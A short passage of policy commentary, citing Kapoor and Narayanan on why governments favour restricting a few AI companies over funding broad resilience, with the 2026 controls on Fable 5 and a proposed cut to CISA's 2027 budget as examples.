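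Agreement has not always led to action. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments find restrictions tempting because a single official can impose them on a few companies, whereas resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies. In 2026, the Trump administration imposed its controls on Fable 5 with one letter. It also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect hospitals and power grids from hackers.
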